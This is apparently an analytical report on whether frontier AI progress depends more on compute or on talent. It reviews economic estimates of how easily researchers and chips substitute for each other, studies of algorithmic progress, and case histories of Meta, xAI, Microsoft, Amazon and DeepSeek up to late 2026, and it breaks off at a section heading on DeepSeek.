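Y = [aL<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)C<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

Here Y is the amount of useful research, L the number of researchers, C the compute available for experiments, and a the weight given to researchers. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − r). Suppose a laboratory has one unit of each input and gives them equal weight (a = 0.5), so that Y = 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, and ten times the compute raises output to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The table shows the results for other elasticities. It also shows the output of a follower with as many researchers as this laboratory but a tenth of its compute, and how many researchers the follower would need to match the laboratory's output.

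| Elasticity | Output with ten times the chips | Output with a tenth of the chips | Researchers needed to offset the missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.43 | 2.8 times as many |

If the elasticity is near zero, a follower that buys a large cluster without hiring anyone gains nothing. At 0.5, even unlimited chips would only double its output. A follower short of chips is worse off at that elasticity, because unlimited hiring would raise its output only from 0.18 to 0.2. At an elasticity of 1, it could in principle make up for the shortage with ten times as many equally good researchers. At 2, it would need fewer than three times as many, which a rich company might manage.

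When the elasticity is low, output depends heavily on whichever input is scarce, which need not be compute. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, once the laboratory has ten times the chips, 1 per cent more researchers adds 0.91 per cent to output and 1 per cent more chips adds only 0.09 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, output depends more on the plentiful input, so 1 per cent more chips adds 0.76 per cent and 1 per cent more researchers adds 0.24 per cent.

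### How four companies responded to cheaper chips

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from company data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They wanted to know whether automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips, but the same number describes what human researchers can do. Their method relies on prices. If chips become half as expensive relative to staff, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per employee if the elasticity is 2, twice as much if it is 1, and no more than before if it is near zero. In general,

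ln(research compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their headcounts, from the data company PitchBook, include staff who do no research. They took wages from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental cost of the chips each company probably had. They had no direct measure of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

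In the baseline model, the elasticity is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies increased compute per employee by more than the change in price. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation that allows for errors in the data. The larger figure gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9. If this is right, researchers and chips are strong substitutes.

The second model assumes that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. What counts is then the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best model:

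near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x describes how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative, x is 1,000. In this model the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 in the simulation. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is consistent with zero and, roughly, with anything up to 0.7. The two models differ so much because each operation became cheaper while experiments became larger. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies did little to replace experiments with people.

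Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other data and measures. The table gives some of the results, with simulated standard errors in brackets.

| Data used | Baseline | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

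The paper describes all of these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is true of the second column, but the 0.89 result is below 1, the point where researchers and compute stop being strong substitutes. The baseline result therefore depends on how one prices a chip.

### Which model to believe

If the baseline model were correct, accounting for training compute should barely change the estimate, but it moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. The baseline also leaves out improvements in algorithms. If these make each hour of experiments more informative, compute became cheaper than chip prices alone would imply, and 2.58 is too high.

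The second model has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes, as they acknowledge. The regression therefore only tests whether headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and it hardly did. The ratio of a third is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the "training" in The Information's figures included many runs that never became products. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

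History gives some support to the second model. For a decade, companies have increased their compute far faster than their staff. If operations and people were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, the latest chips should have added almost nothing, yet companies keep buying more. The second model can explain why more chips are still worth buying, because the number of near-frontier experiments has grown much less than the number of operations.

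Both models assume that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If a company wants more researchers but can't find them, and spends the money on chips instead, its compute per employee rises just as it would if chips were a good substitute for people. A shortage of talent could therefore look like easy substitution in the baseline model.

Neither model tests the claim that a few exceptional people make the difference, because both count all employees equally. Both also adjust for any constant difference in productivity between companies, so they can't show whether one company's researchers are better than another's. If either model were reliable, a follower could use it to estimate how much ordinary hiring would compensate for a lack of chips.

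Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive". They suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would have to answer very precisely, because in the worked example doubling the compute alone raises output to 1.33 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times at an elasticity of 2, a difference few people could judge. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two cases much better, at 1.8 times against 4.3, but fewer managers would have relevant experience.

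### What research budgets imply

Company budgets give a cruder estimate of each input's value. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more of an input equals that input's share of research spending. This is because such a company would already have moved a dollar from salaries to chips if it could gain by doing so.

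To apply this to followers, one must first exclude final training runs, which Denain and Wu put at 12 per cent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The exact breakdown of the remaining compute is unknown.

According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, compute made up about 70 per cent of R&D spending on compute and staff at both Z.ai and MiniMax, excluding final training runs. If the cost-share rule held, doubling research compute would speed up their research by a factor of 2<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 1.6, while doubling staff would speed it up by 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.2. Compute would therefore be the binding constraint at both companies.

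But the rule holds only if the companies can buy what they want. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, so extra compute may be worth more to them than its share of spending suggests. The same may be true of extra staff if the companies can't find enough experienced researchers. The budgets do show that followers still need experiments. A developer that knew exactly what to do could spend nearly all its R&D compute on the final run, but even MiniMax spent less than a quarter of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax may have spent a larger share on final runs than the others because it saved on experiments by copying what others had found, but with so few companies the difference could also be chance.

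### How much does a company's "secret sauce" matter?

A different approach is to compare finished models. If two companies train with the same amount of compute and one gets a better model, the difference must come from something else, such as better methods, data or engineering. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They then divided the differences in scores into four parts:

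log-odds of a correct answer = training compute + progress shared by all developers + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Company effects explain 14 to 34 per cent, depending on which models Mertens and colleagues include, though their introduction gives a narrower range of 14 to 18. The remainder, which is specific to individual models, is 32 to 47 per cent. It includes wide differences between models from the same company. At the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

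At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88 per cent of the performance of the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also break down the improvement between the two, and make the same comparison for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 per cent after correction for guessing.

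| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than is typical for an OpenAI model. Below the frontier, Nvidia matched an older Google model with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and Nvidia's own techniques contributed about equally to that saving. A follower with a good team can therefore reach an old level of capability with far less compute than the leader used, but reaching the current frontier took a great deal of compute.

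The frontier result depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. The table uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI's mid-range estimate of the chips and time used for the same run would allow only 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, even if every chip ran at full speed throughout. With that lower figure and nothing else in the equation changed, compute would contribute about 2.3 points of the 2.5-point gain instead of 2.9, which is still most of it. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out all models whose compute figures came from the same source as the table's GPT-4.5 estimate.

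The share of variation each factor explains depends on how much that factor happened to vary, so a ninefold difference in shares does not mean that compute is nine times as important as talent. Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in this period, far more than any company's technique improved. Compute can explain very little of the difference between two developers with similar clusters. OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their training runs differed by the same factor, the advantage would be worth 0.12 in log-odds, half as much as a technique that doubled the efficiency of training.

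The company effects are a poor guide to who has the best researchers. Mertens and colleagues convert them into multiples of compute, which make Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as a small developer and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are about 10, 9 and 13, but the errors are so large that none of these three differs reliably from 1. Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest, though neither has led the frontier. There is weak evidence that developers that concentrate on smaller models score better. The company effect also includes data and the use of stronger "teacher" models, so a company that distils a rival's model will appear to have excellent technique of its own.

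The study is also becoming dated, because reasoning models have since become the leading models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale.

### Do new ideas need compute too?

Even if compute decides who leads, a small team might still come up with the next important method. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how much compute it has taken to develop such methods, to learn whether legal limits on compute would slow research. His *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

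Most of the innovations needed little compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on a machine with eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on one machine with eight chips. The most demanding innovation on the list, a way of training a model to predict several pieces of text at once, took 3.85 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, almost 10,000 times as many. Even that would cost only about $500,000 today, assuming H100s that run at 40 per cent of full speed and rent for $2 an hour. MiniMax could afford many projects of that size on its 2025 budget.

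A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing operations but a lot of hardware. These were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, such as methods for splitting a model across many chips. Researchers could test them in minutes because they only had to check that the answers stayed the same, but some tests needed the equivalent of several hundred H100s at once. A follower with a small cluster would struggle to develop such methods, and would also have less use for them.

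Barnett found that the number of operations needed for an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

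That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, mainly because the published papers describe only the experiments that worked. In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on R&D compute, excluding final training runs, which is enough for about 9,000 projects as large as the biggest on Barnett's list. OpenAI certainly didn't make 9,000 comparable discoveries, so much of the money must have gone on failures, checks at larger scale, and work that doesn't resemble a published experiment. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though he adds that they might manage with less if they had to. His list also leaves out post-training and everything the closed laboratories have kept secret.

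### Methods that pay off only at scale

A discovery made with little compute can still be worth much more to a company with a large cluster. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, much less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

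The missing gains seem to lie at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient in small runs and 29 times as efficient in larger ones. If that trend continued up to the compute budgets of 2023, an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient. A 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, and the two large ones account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

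The extrapolation is very large, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and Llama 2 70B has 70 billion. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the designs were off by a quarter. But they didn't run experiments on data quality or cover anything after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

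If the result holds, an improvement that everyone shares can widen the leader's advantage. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for such improvements, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower 10, and the whole field's algorithms improve from 5 to 50. The leader's capability rises from 500 to 5,000. The follower's rises from 50 to 100 and then stops, because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. The leader's advantage grows from 10 times to 50 times, although both had access to the same algorithms.

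Such methods are also harder for a follower to discover because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an important idea may even make a small model worse. This suggests that Barnett's list is biased, because experiments that use little compute can only find methods whose benefits already show at small scale.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an explanation that is more hopeful for followers. Researchers may have found methods suited to large clusters because they were working with large clusters. If so, a developer with few chips and a strong team could look for methods suited to small ones, and might find gains that the leaders have had no reason to pursue.

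### From a compute gap to months of lag

Some of these results concern how fast the whole field moves, while others concern the distance between two companies. Progress that every developer shares raises the leader's effective compute and the follower's by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. It does shorten the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level:

months needed = 12 × ln(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of the follower's)

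Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010 and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. A follower that keeps up with both trends multiplies its effective compute by about 13.5 a year. If it has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, it needs about 11 months to reach the leader's present level. If it can't get more chips and relies on better algorithms alone, it needs 25 months. These figures are rough because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce and training runs no longer grow as regularly as they did.

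The same formula gives a value for talent. A team whose private methods double training efficiency cuts the 11 months by about three, and a team whose methods quadruple it cuts them by about six. If the leader has private methods too, the leader's efficiency gains offset the team's.

Followers may not be able to count on shared progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up, and it assumes that improvements in algorithms and hardware reach everyone. It concedes that catching up could be much slower if frontier companies keep their innovations secret, but argues that small developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. That may be too late for a follower trying to match this year's models before customers move on to the next ones.

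## What happened to companies with plenty of chips?

Meta and xAI come closest to a natural experiment on whether chips are enough. Both bought enormous clusters, fell well behind the leaders, and had come close to them again by the end of summer 2026. Meta did so after hiring a new research team, and xAI after losing every co-founder Elon Musk had recruited. Their records show that ample compute was not enough, but not whether talent would have been enough without it, because both companies kept buying chips throughout.

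xAI and Meta had plenty of chips, but neither had more compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, xAI had half as much compute as Anthropic and Meta's laboratory had about five-sixths as much, though the Meta figure is very uncertain. Meta is the better test of whether compute limits developers, because such a small shortfall can hardly explain why Anthropic was at the front that winter while Meta had released no competitive model for months.

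### Meta's chips and Llama 4

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and computing power equivalent to almost 600,000 H100s when its other chips were included. In October he told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, a bigger cluster than any he had seen reported elsewhere. Meta's capital spending that year was $39.2 billion, although many of its chips were used for advertising and recommendations instead of AI research.

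Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. An "experimental" version of the larger one, Maverick, took second place on Arena. Arena's operators complained that Meta hadn't made clear it had tuned this version to please voters. The version that anyone could download came 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

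Meta also announced Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters that was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release, and Meta never released it. Behemoth is the clearest sign that chips were not Meta's main problem, since the company had enough of them to train a giant model but couldn't make it good enough.

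Meta had also been losing researchers. In May 2025 Business Insider reported that 11 of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper, published two years earlier, had left. Two of the 11 had co-founded Mistral, and others had followed them there. This fits the idea that Meta was short of talent, but the count leaves out anyone Meta hired to replace them.

### A new laboratory

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meet TBD Lab, Meta's Superintelligence SWAT Team*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that by August Meta had hired at least 18 researchers from OpenAI and a number from Google, some of them for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta had also offered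 at least two packages worth $1 billion over several years, though that doesn't mean anyone was paid that much.

Most of the recruits joined TBD Lab, a small group within the division. The lab began by working with the existing Llama team on another Llama model. Meta also moved nine of its infrastructure engineers into the division after Thinking Machines tried to hire some of them. A spokesman said Meta had planned the move and the changes to their pay regardless.

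Meta also lost people. Wired reported in August 2025 that two of the recruits had already returned to OpenAI. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI units but spared TBD Lab, and LeCun left at the end of the year to start his own company. Meta had handed its main project to a small and very expensive group while shrinking much of the rest of its AI staff.

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points on the Intelligence Index, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It did well on health questions and images, but *Life After Llama* notes that it fell short in coding and agentic work, the two areas rivals were focusing on.

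Meta then released three updates in five months. The table compares each Muse Spark model with xAI's best model and the leader, using scores that Artificial Analysis published in *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2*, *Muse Spark 1.3* and *xAI has launched Grok 4.3*. The leaders' scores for April come from LabIndex, a site that catalogues AI models. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised the index between April and July and again in August.

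| 2026 | Meta | xAI (later SpaceXAI) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark, 52 | Grok 4.3, 53 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 |
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Grok 4.5, 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Grok 4.5, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3, 61 | Grok 4.6, 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 |

A stronger setting of Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta offered only to partners, scored 62. That matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 12 weeks earlier. For comparison, Llama 4 Maverick scores 14 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used in August, according to its *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

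These scores overstate Meta's strength, however. In September, Artificial Analysis put Muse Spark 1.3 five points behind GPT-6 Astra, at 48 to 53. In October it revised its index, adding harder tasks and raising the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 60 per cent. On the revised index, Meta's model scored 37 and Astra scored 57, a gap of 20 points. Meta may have tuned its model to the older public tests, or the model may be weaker at the long scientific and coding tasks that the revision added.

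Muse Wonder Full, Meta's October model, probably fell back in the same way. It was two points behind the best model on the old index. On the new one, the leader scored 58 and Muse Wonder Full could have scored at most 50, which was Google's score in sixth place. Even so, Meta had recovered a lot of ground since Llama 4.

### How much of the recovery came from people?

Meta's capital spending rose 84 per cent, from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, the year it hired its new team. Reports of the recovery usually credit both the spending and the hiring. The Indian Express' *What is the 'Muse Wonder' model*, for example, mentions the "aggressive hiring spree" along with hundreds of billions of dollars for infrastructure. Because staff and chips changed together, a before-and-after comparison can't completely separate their effects, but the order of events helps.

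Meta already had plenty of chips when it trained Llama 4, but the model was poor. Much of the extra money it spent in 2025 went on data centres that take a long time to build, so it can't all have helped Muse Spark, which was released in April 2026. The new staff arrived in the summer of 2025 and could start at once. For Muse Spark, at least, they are a likelier explanation for the improvement than the extra spending.

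Meta's reported gain in efficiency supports this. According to LabIndex, Muse Spark reaches the level of Llama 4 Maverick with a tenth of the compute. The figure presumably comes from Meta, since outsiders don't know how much compute either model took. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the field becomes about three times as efficient each year, so a developer that only kept pace would have become about three times as efficient between the two releases. Meta's tenfold gain is about three times that. To get that extra gain from hardware alone, Meta would have had to triple the compute behind the model.

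Unusual talent doesn't account for all of that extra factor. Maverick was weak for its date, and using known methods to catch up is easier than discovering new ones, particularly for people who have just come from OpenAI and Google and remember what worked there. Maverick also lacked the long reasoning that o1 and R1 had already shown to be effective. The old Llama team might also have added it within a year and improved its models a good deal.

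Scale mattered more for Meta's next model, Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg called it "a much larger and more advanced class of models" than Muse Spark, as quoted in NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data centre in Ohio that opened in 2026, according to Mint's *Meta launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full AI models*. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it said the results validated a redesign that it would use to build larger models. Most likely, Meta was short of talent in 2025, and extra chips became very useful again once the new team had a method that worked.

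Other changes could have produced part of the improvement. Wang's division had Zuckerberg's close attention and could throw out the Llama designs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the process as "rebuilding our foundations", which covers software, data and organisation as well as people. A company can also have good researchers and manage them badly. LeCun said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4, and outsiders can't easily tell whether those people lacked ability or Meta rushed them.

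### xAI's quick start

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with 11 co-founders who had worked at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so it began with experienced researchers as well as money. xAI says it built Colossus, its first cluster in Memphis, in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and said the model used ten times the compute of earlier leading models.

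xAI's record is better evidence that compute limits developers than anything in Meta's. Within about two years of xAI's launch, Grok 3 took first place on Arena and Grok 4 briefly led the Intelligence Index. Mistral was founded in the same year by researchers from Meta and DeepMind, but it had far fewer chips, and by December 2025 its models still hadn't matched o1, which Grok 4 had passed. Both companies began with strong teams, and xAI, which had a huge cluster, got much closer to the front, though they also differed in other ways, including strategy.

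xAI's founders began to leave before Grok 3 came out. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in February that half of the founding team had gone and that the exact reasons were unclear.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in the same month. Guodong Zhang, who ran image generation, announced his departure on 12 March. Musk wrote on X that day that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The last two founders, Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, a close aide to Musk, had reportedly left by the end of March. Their departures are less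 certain than Zhang's, because neither man appears to have announced his publicly and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) relies partly on Business Insider for them.

### Chips to spare

By spring 2026 xAI was renting chips to a competitor. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice the 2025 operating loss of SpaceX's AI division, which Tunguz, an investor who analysed SpaceX's prospectus, puts at $6.4 billion. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) treats the deal as proof that xAI couldn't use Colossus 1, its older data centre.

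It would have been strange for xAI to lease so much compute to a rival if compute had been what was holding it back. The deal suggests that an additional chip was worth more to Anthropic's researchers and customers than to xAI's. But SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and had good reason to want a steady income from its data centres. It also kept Colossus 2, which is newer and larger. The lease therefore shows that xAI had more chips than it could use profitably then, but it is much weaker evidence of how many its researchers wanted.

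The article also said that Meta had never made a cutting-edge general model and that there was "no obvious reason" to expect one. Its judgments of both companies were soon out of date. In July SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, released Grok 4.5. In August Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported that the company's next model, Grok 4.6, scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.3, released in April, scored only 38 on the same version of the index. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) noted that a year earlier nobody would have expected such a combination of performance and price from either Meta or SpaceXAI.

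SpaceXAI made its largest measured advance about four and a half months after the last of its 11 founders reportedly left, which counts against a simple version of the talent argument. However, the founders were only a small part of its staff, and some of the work behind these models probably dates from before they left. SpaceXAI also had help from Cursor, an AI coding tools company that SpaceX bought, and Artificial Analysis (2026) congratulated both companies when Grok 4.5 came out. Cursor's engineers know a great deal about how programmers use models, and Grok 4.6 was strongest on agentic work. The founders turned out to be replaceable, but this doesn't show that skilled researchers in general are.

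### Grok in the autumn

SpaceXAI could not keep up the pace, and Musk postponed Grok 4.7, which he had promised for 12 September. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), the delay may have come from a penalty on long answers during reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI seems to have set the penalty too high, so the model stopped working on hard tasks too soon and didn't check its work carefully. More chips would not have fixed this, because the problem was in what the training rewarded.

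SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 afterwards, but no Grok model was among the top six on the Intelligence Index at the end of October. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives the previous model 31 points on the revised index, one fewer than GLM-5.3 and the latest DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received. Those models come from Chinese companies that can't legally buy most of the chips SpaceXAI uses. SpaceX also owned the world's largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI listed at about 946 megawatts in September. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spread their compute over many sites, so owning the largest site doesn't give a company the most compute overall, but SpaceXAI wasn't short of compute.

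The next model, Grok 4.8, also had problems. It has 2.5 trillion parameters, and Musk said in September that its main training would finish that week. In November it was still in reinforcement learning, and he admitted that it was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which was then seven weeks old. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good'*, engineers had spent a long time cleaning data and had replaced two standard software packages with their own code, partly with help from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business. This work needs skilled people, and SpaceXAI had just lost many of its most experienced ones. But building new software often delays a product even at a well-staffed company, and the work may help later models.

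Management may also have held Grok back. SpaceX's prospectus warns investors that Musk's other companies divert his attention, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't prove that his absence slowed Grok. But Musk also set the deadlines and decided on the rebuilding, and frequent changes of direction could have both driven out researchers and delayed the models. If so, the departures were partly a result of Grok's problems rather than their cause.

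### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of chips, but most of these chips were never available to the companies' own researchers. The fact that their own models have trailed those of Meta and SpaceXAI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that chips are not enough.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI held it back. The contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI alone until October 2025, and according to Mustafa Suleyman, it also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. Microsoft also started late because it had relied on OpenAI's models. It trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100s, less than a sixth of the number in xAI's first Memphis cluster. Because Microsoft used so few of its chips to train its own model, we can infer little about what it could have done with all of them.

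Amazon had promised much of its compute to others. It rents chips to cloud customers, and in October 2025 it opened Project Rainier, a cluster with almost 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic's use. Amazon's own Nova models never came near the frontier, and Business Insider reported in July 2026 that the company was phasing out most of them. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the same month that the company would pursue a frontier model.

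Microsoft and Amazon had weaker reasons to lead than Meta or SpaceXAI did. Both have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and both sell access to other developers' models. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that the heads of both companies now say publicly that they are comfortable with others leading, but adds that this is easy to say for a company that isn't at the frontier and partly owns the ones that are. Whether or not they chose to trail, both have put far less effort into leading than their chip purchases suggest, so their weak models are poor evidence of a shortage of talent.

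## What happened to strong teams short of chips?

The best-known strong team with few chips is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng started in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States stopped their sale to China in October 2022. DeepSeek therefore began with more compute than most Chinese start-ups, though far less than OpenAI or Google. In China, Moonshot, Zhipu and, to a lesser extent, Alibaba have also been short of chips. So have Mistral in France and two American start-ups run by former leaders of OpenAI. Some of these developers have come within months of the frontier, but none is known to have taken the overall lead.

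### DeepSeek's staff

In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he mostly hired recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, PhD students close to finishing, and people a few years into their careers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution later traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek mostly developed its own researchers, whereas Meta rebuilt its team in 2025 by hiring people who had trained leading models elsewhere.

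Liang also said that staff could use the company's cluster without approval. Multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's most important methods, saves memory by compressing the record a model keeps of earlier text. It began as a young researcher's own idea, and a team then spent months making it work. Liang's account supports the argument that a few people with good judgement matter a lot, but DeepSeek also had enough chips to let a young researcher try something unplanned.

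*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying in the same interview that money had "never been the problem" but the ban on shipping advanced chips was. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each half as efficient. By that estimate, Chinese developers were short of know-how as well as chips in mid-2024. DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later, so the gap in methods may have narrowed since.

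### How DeepSeek saves compute

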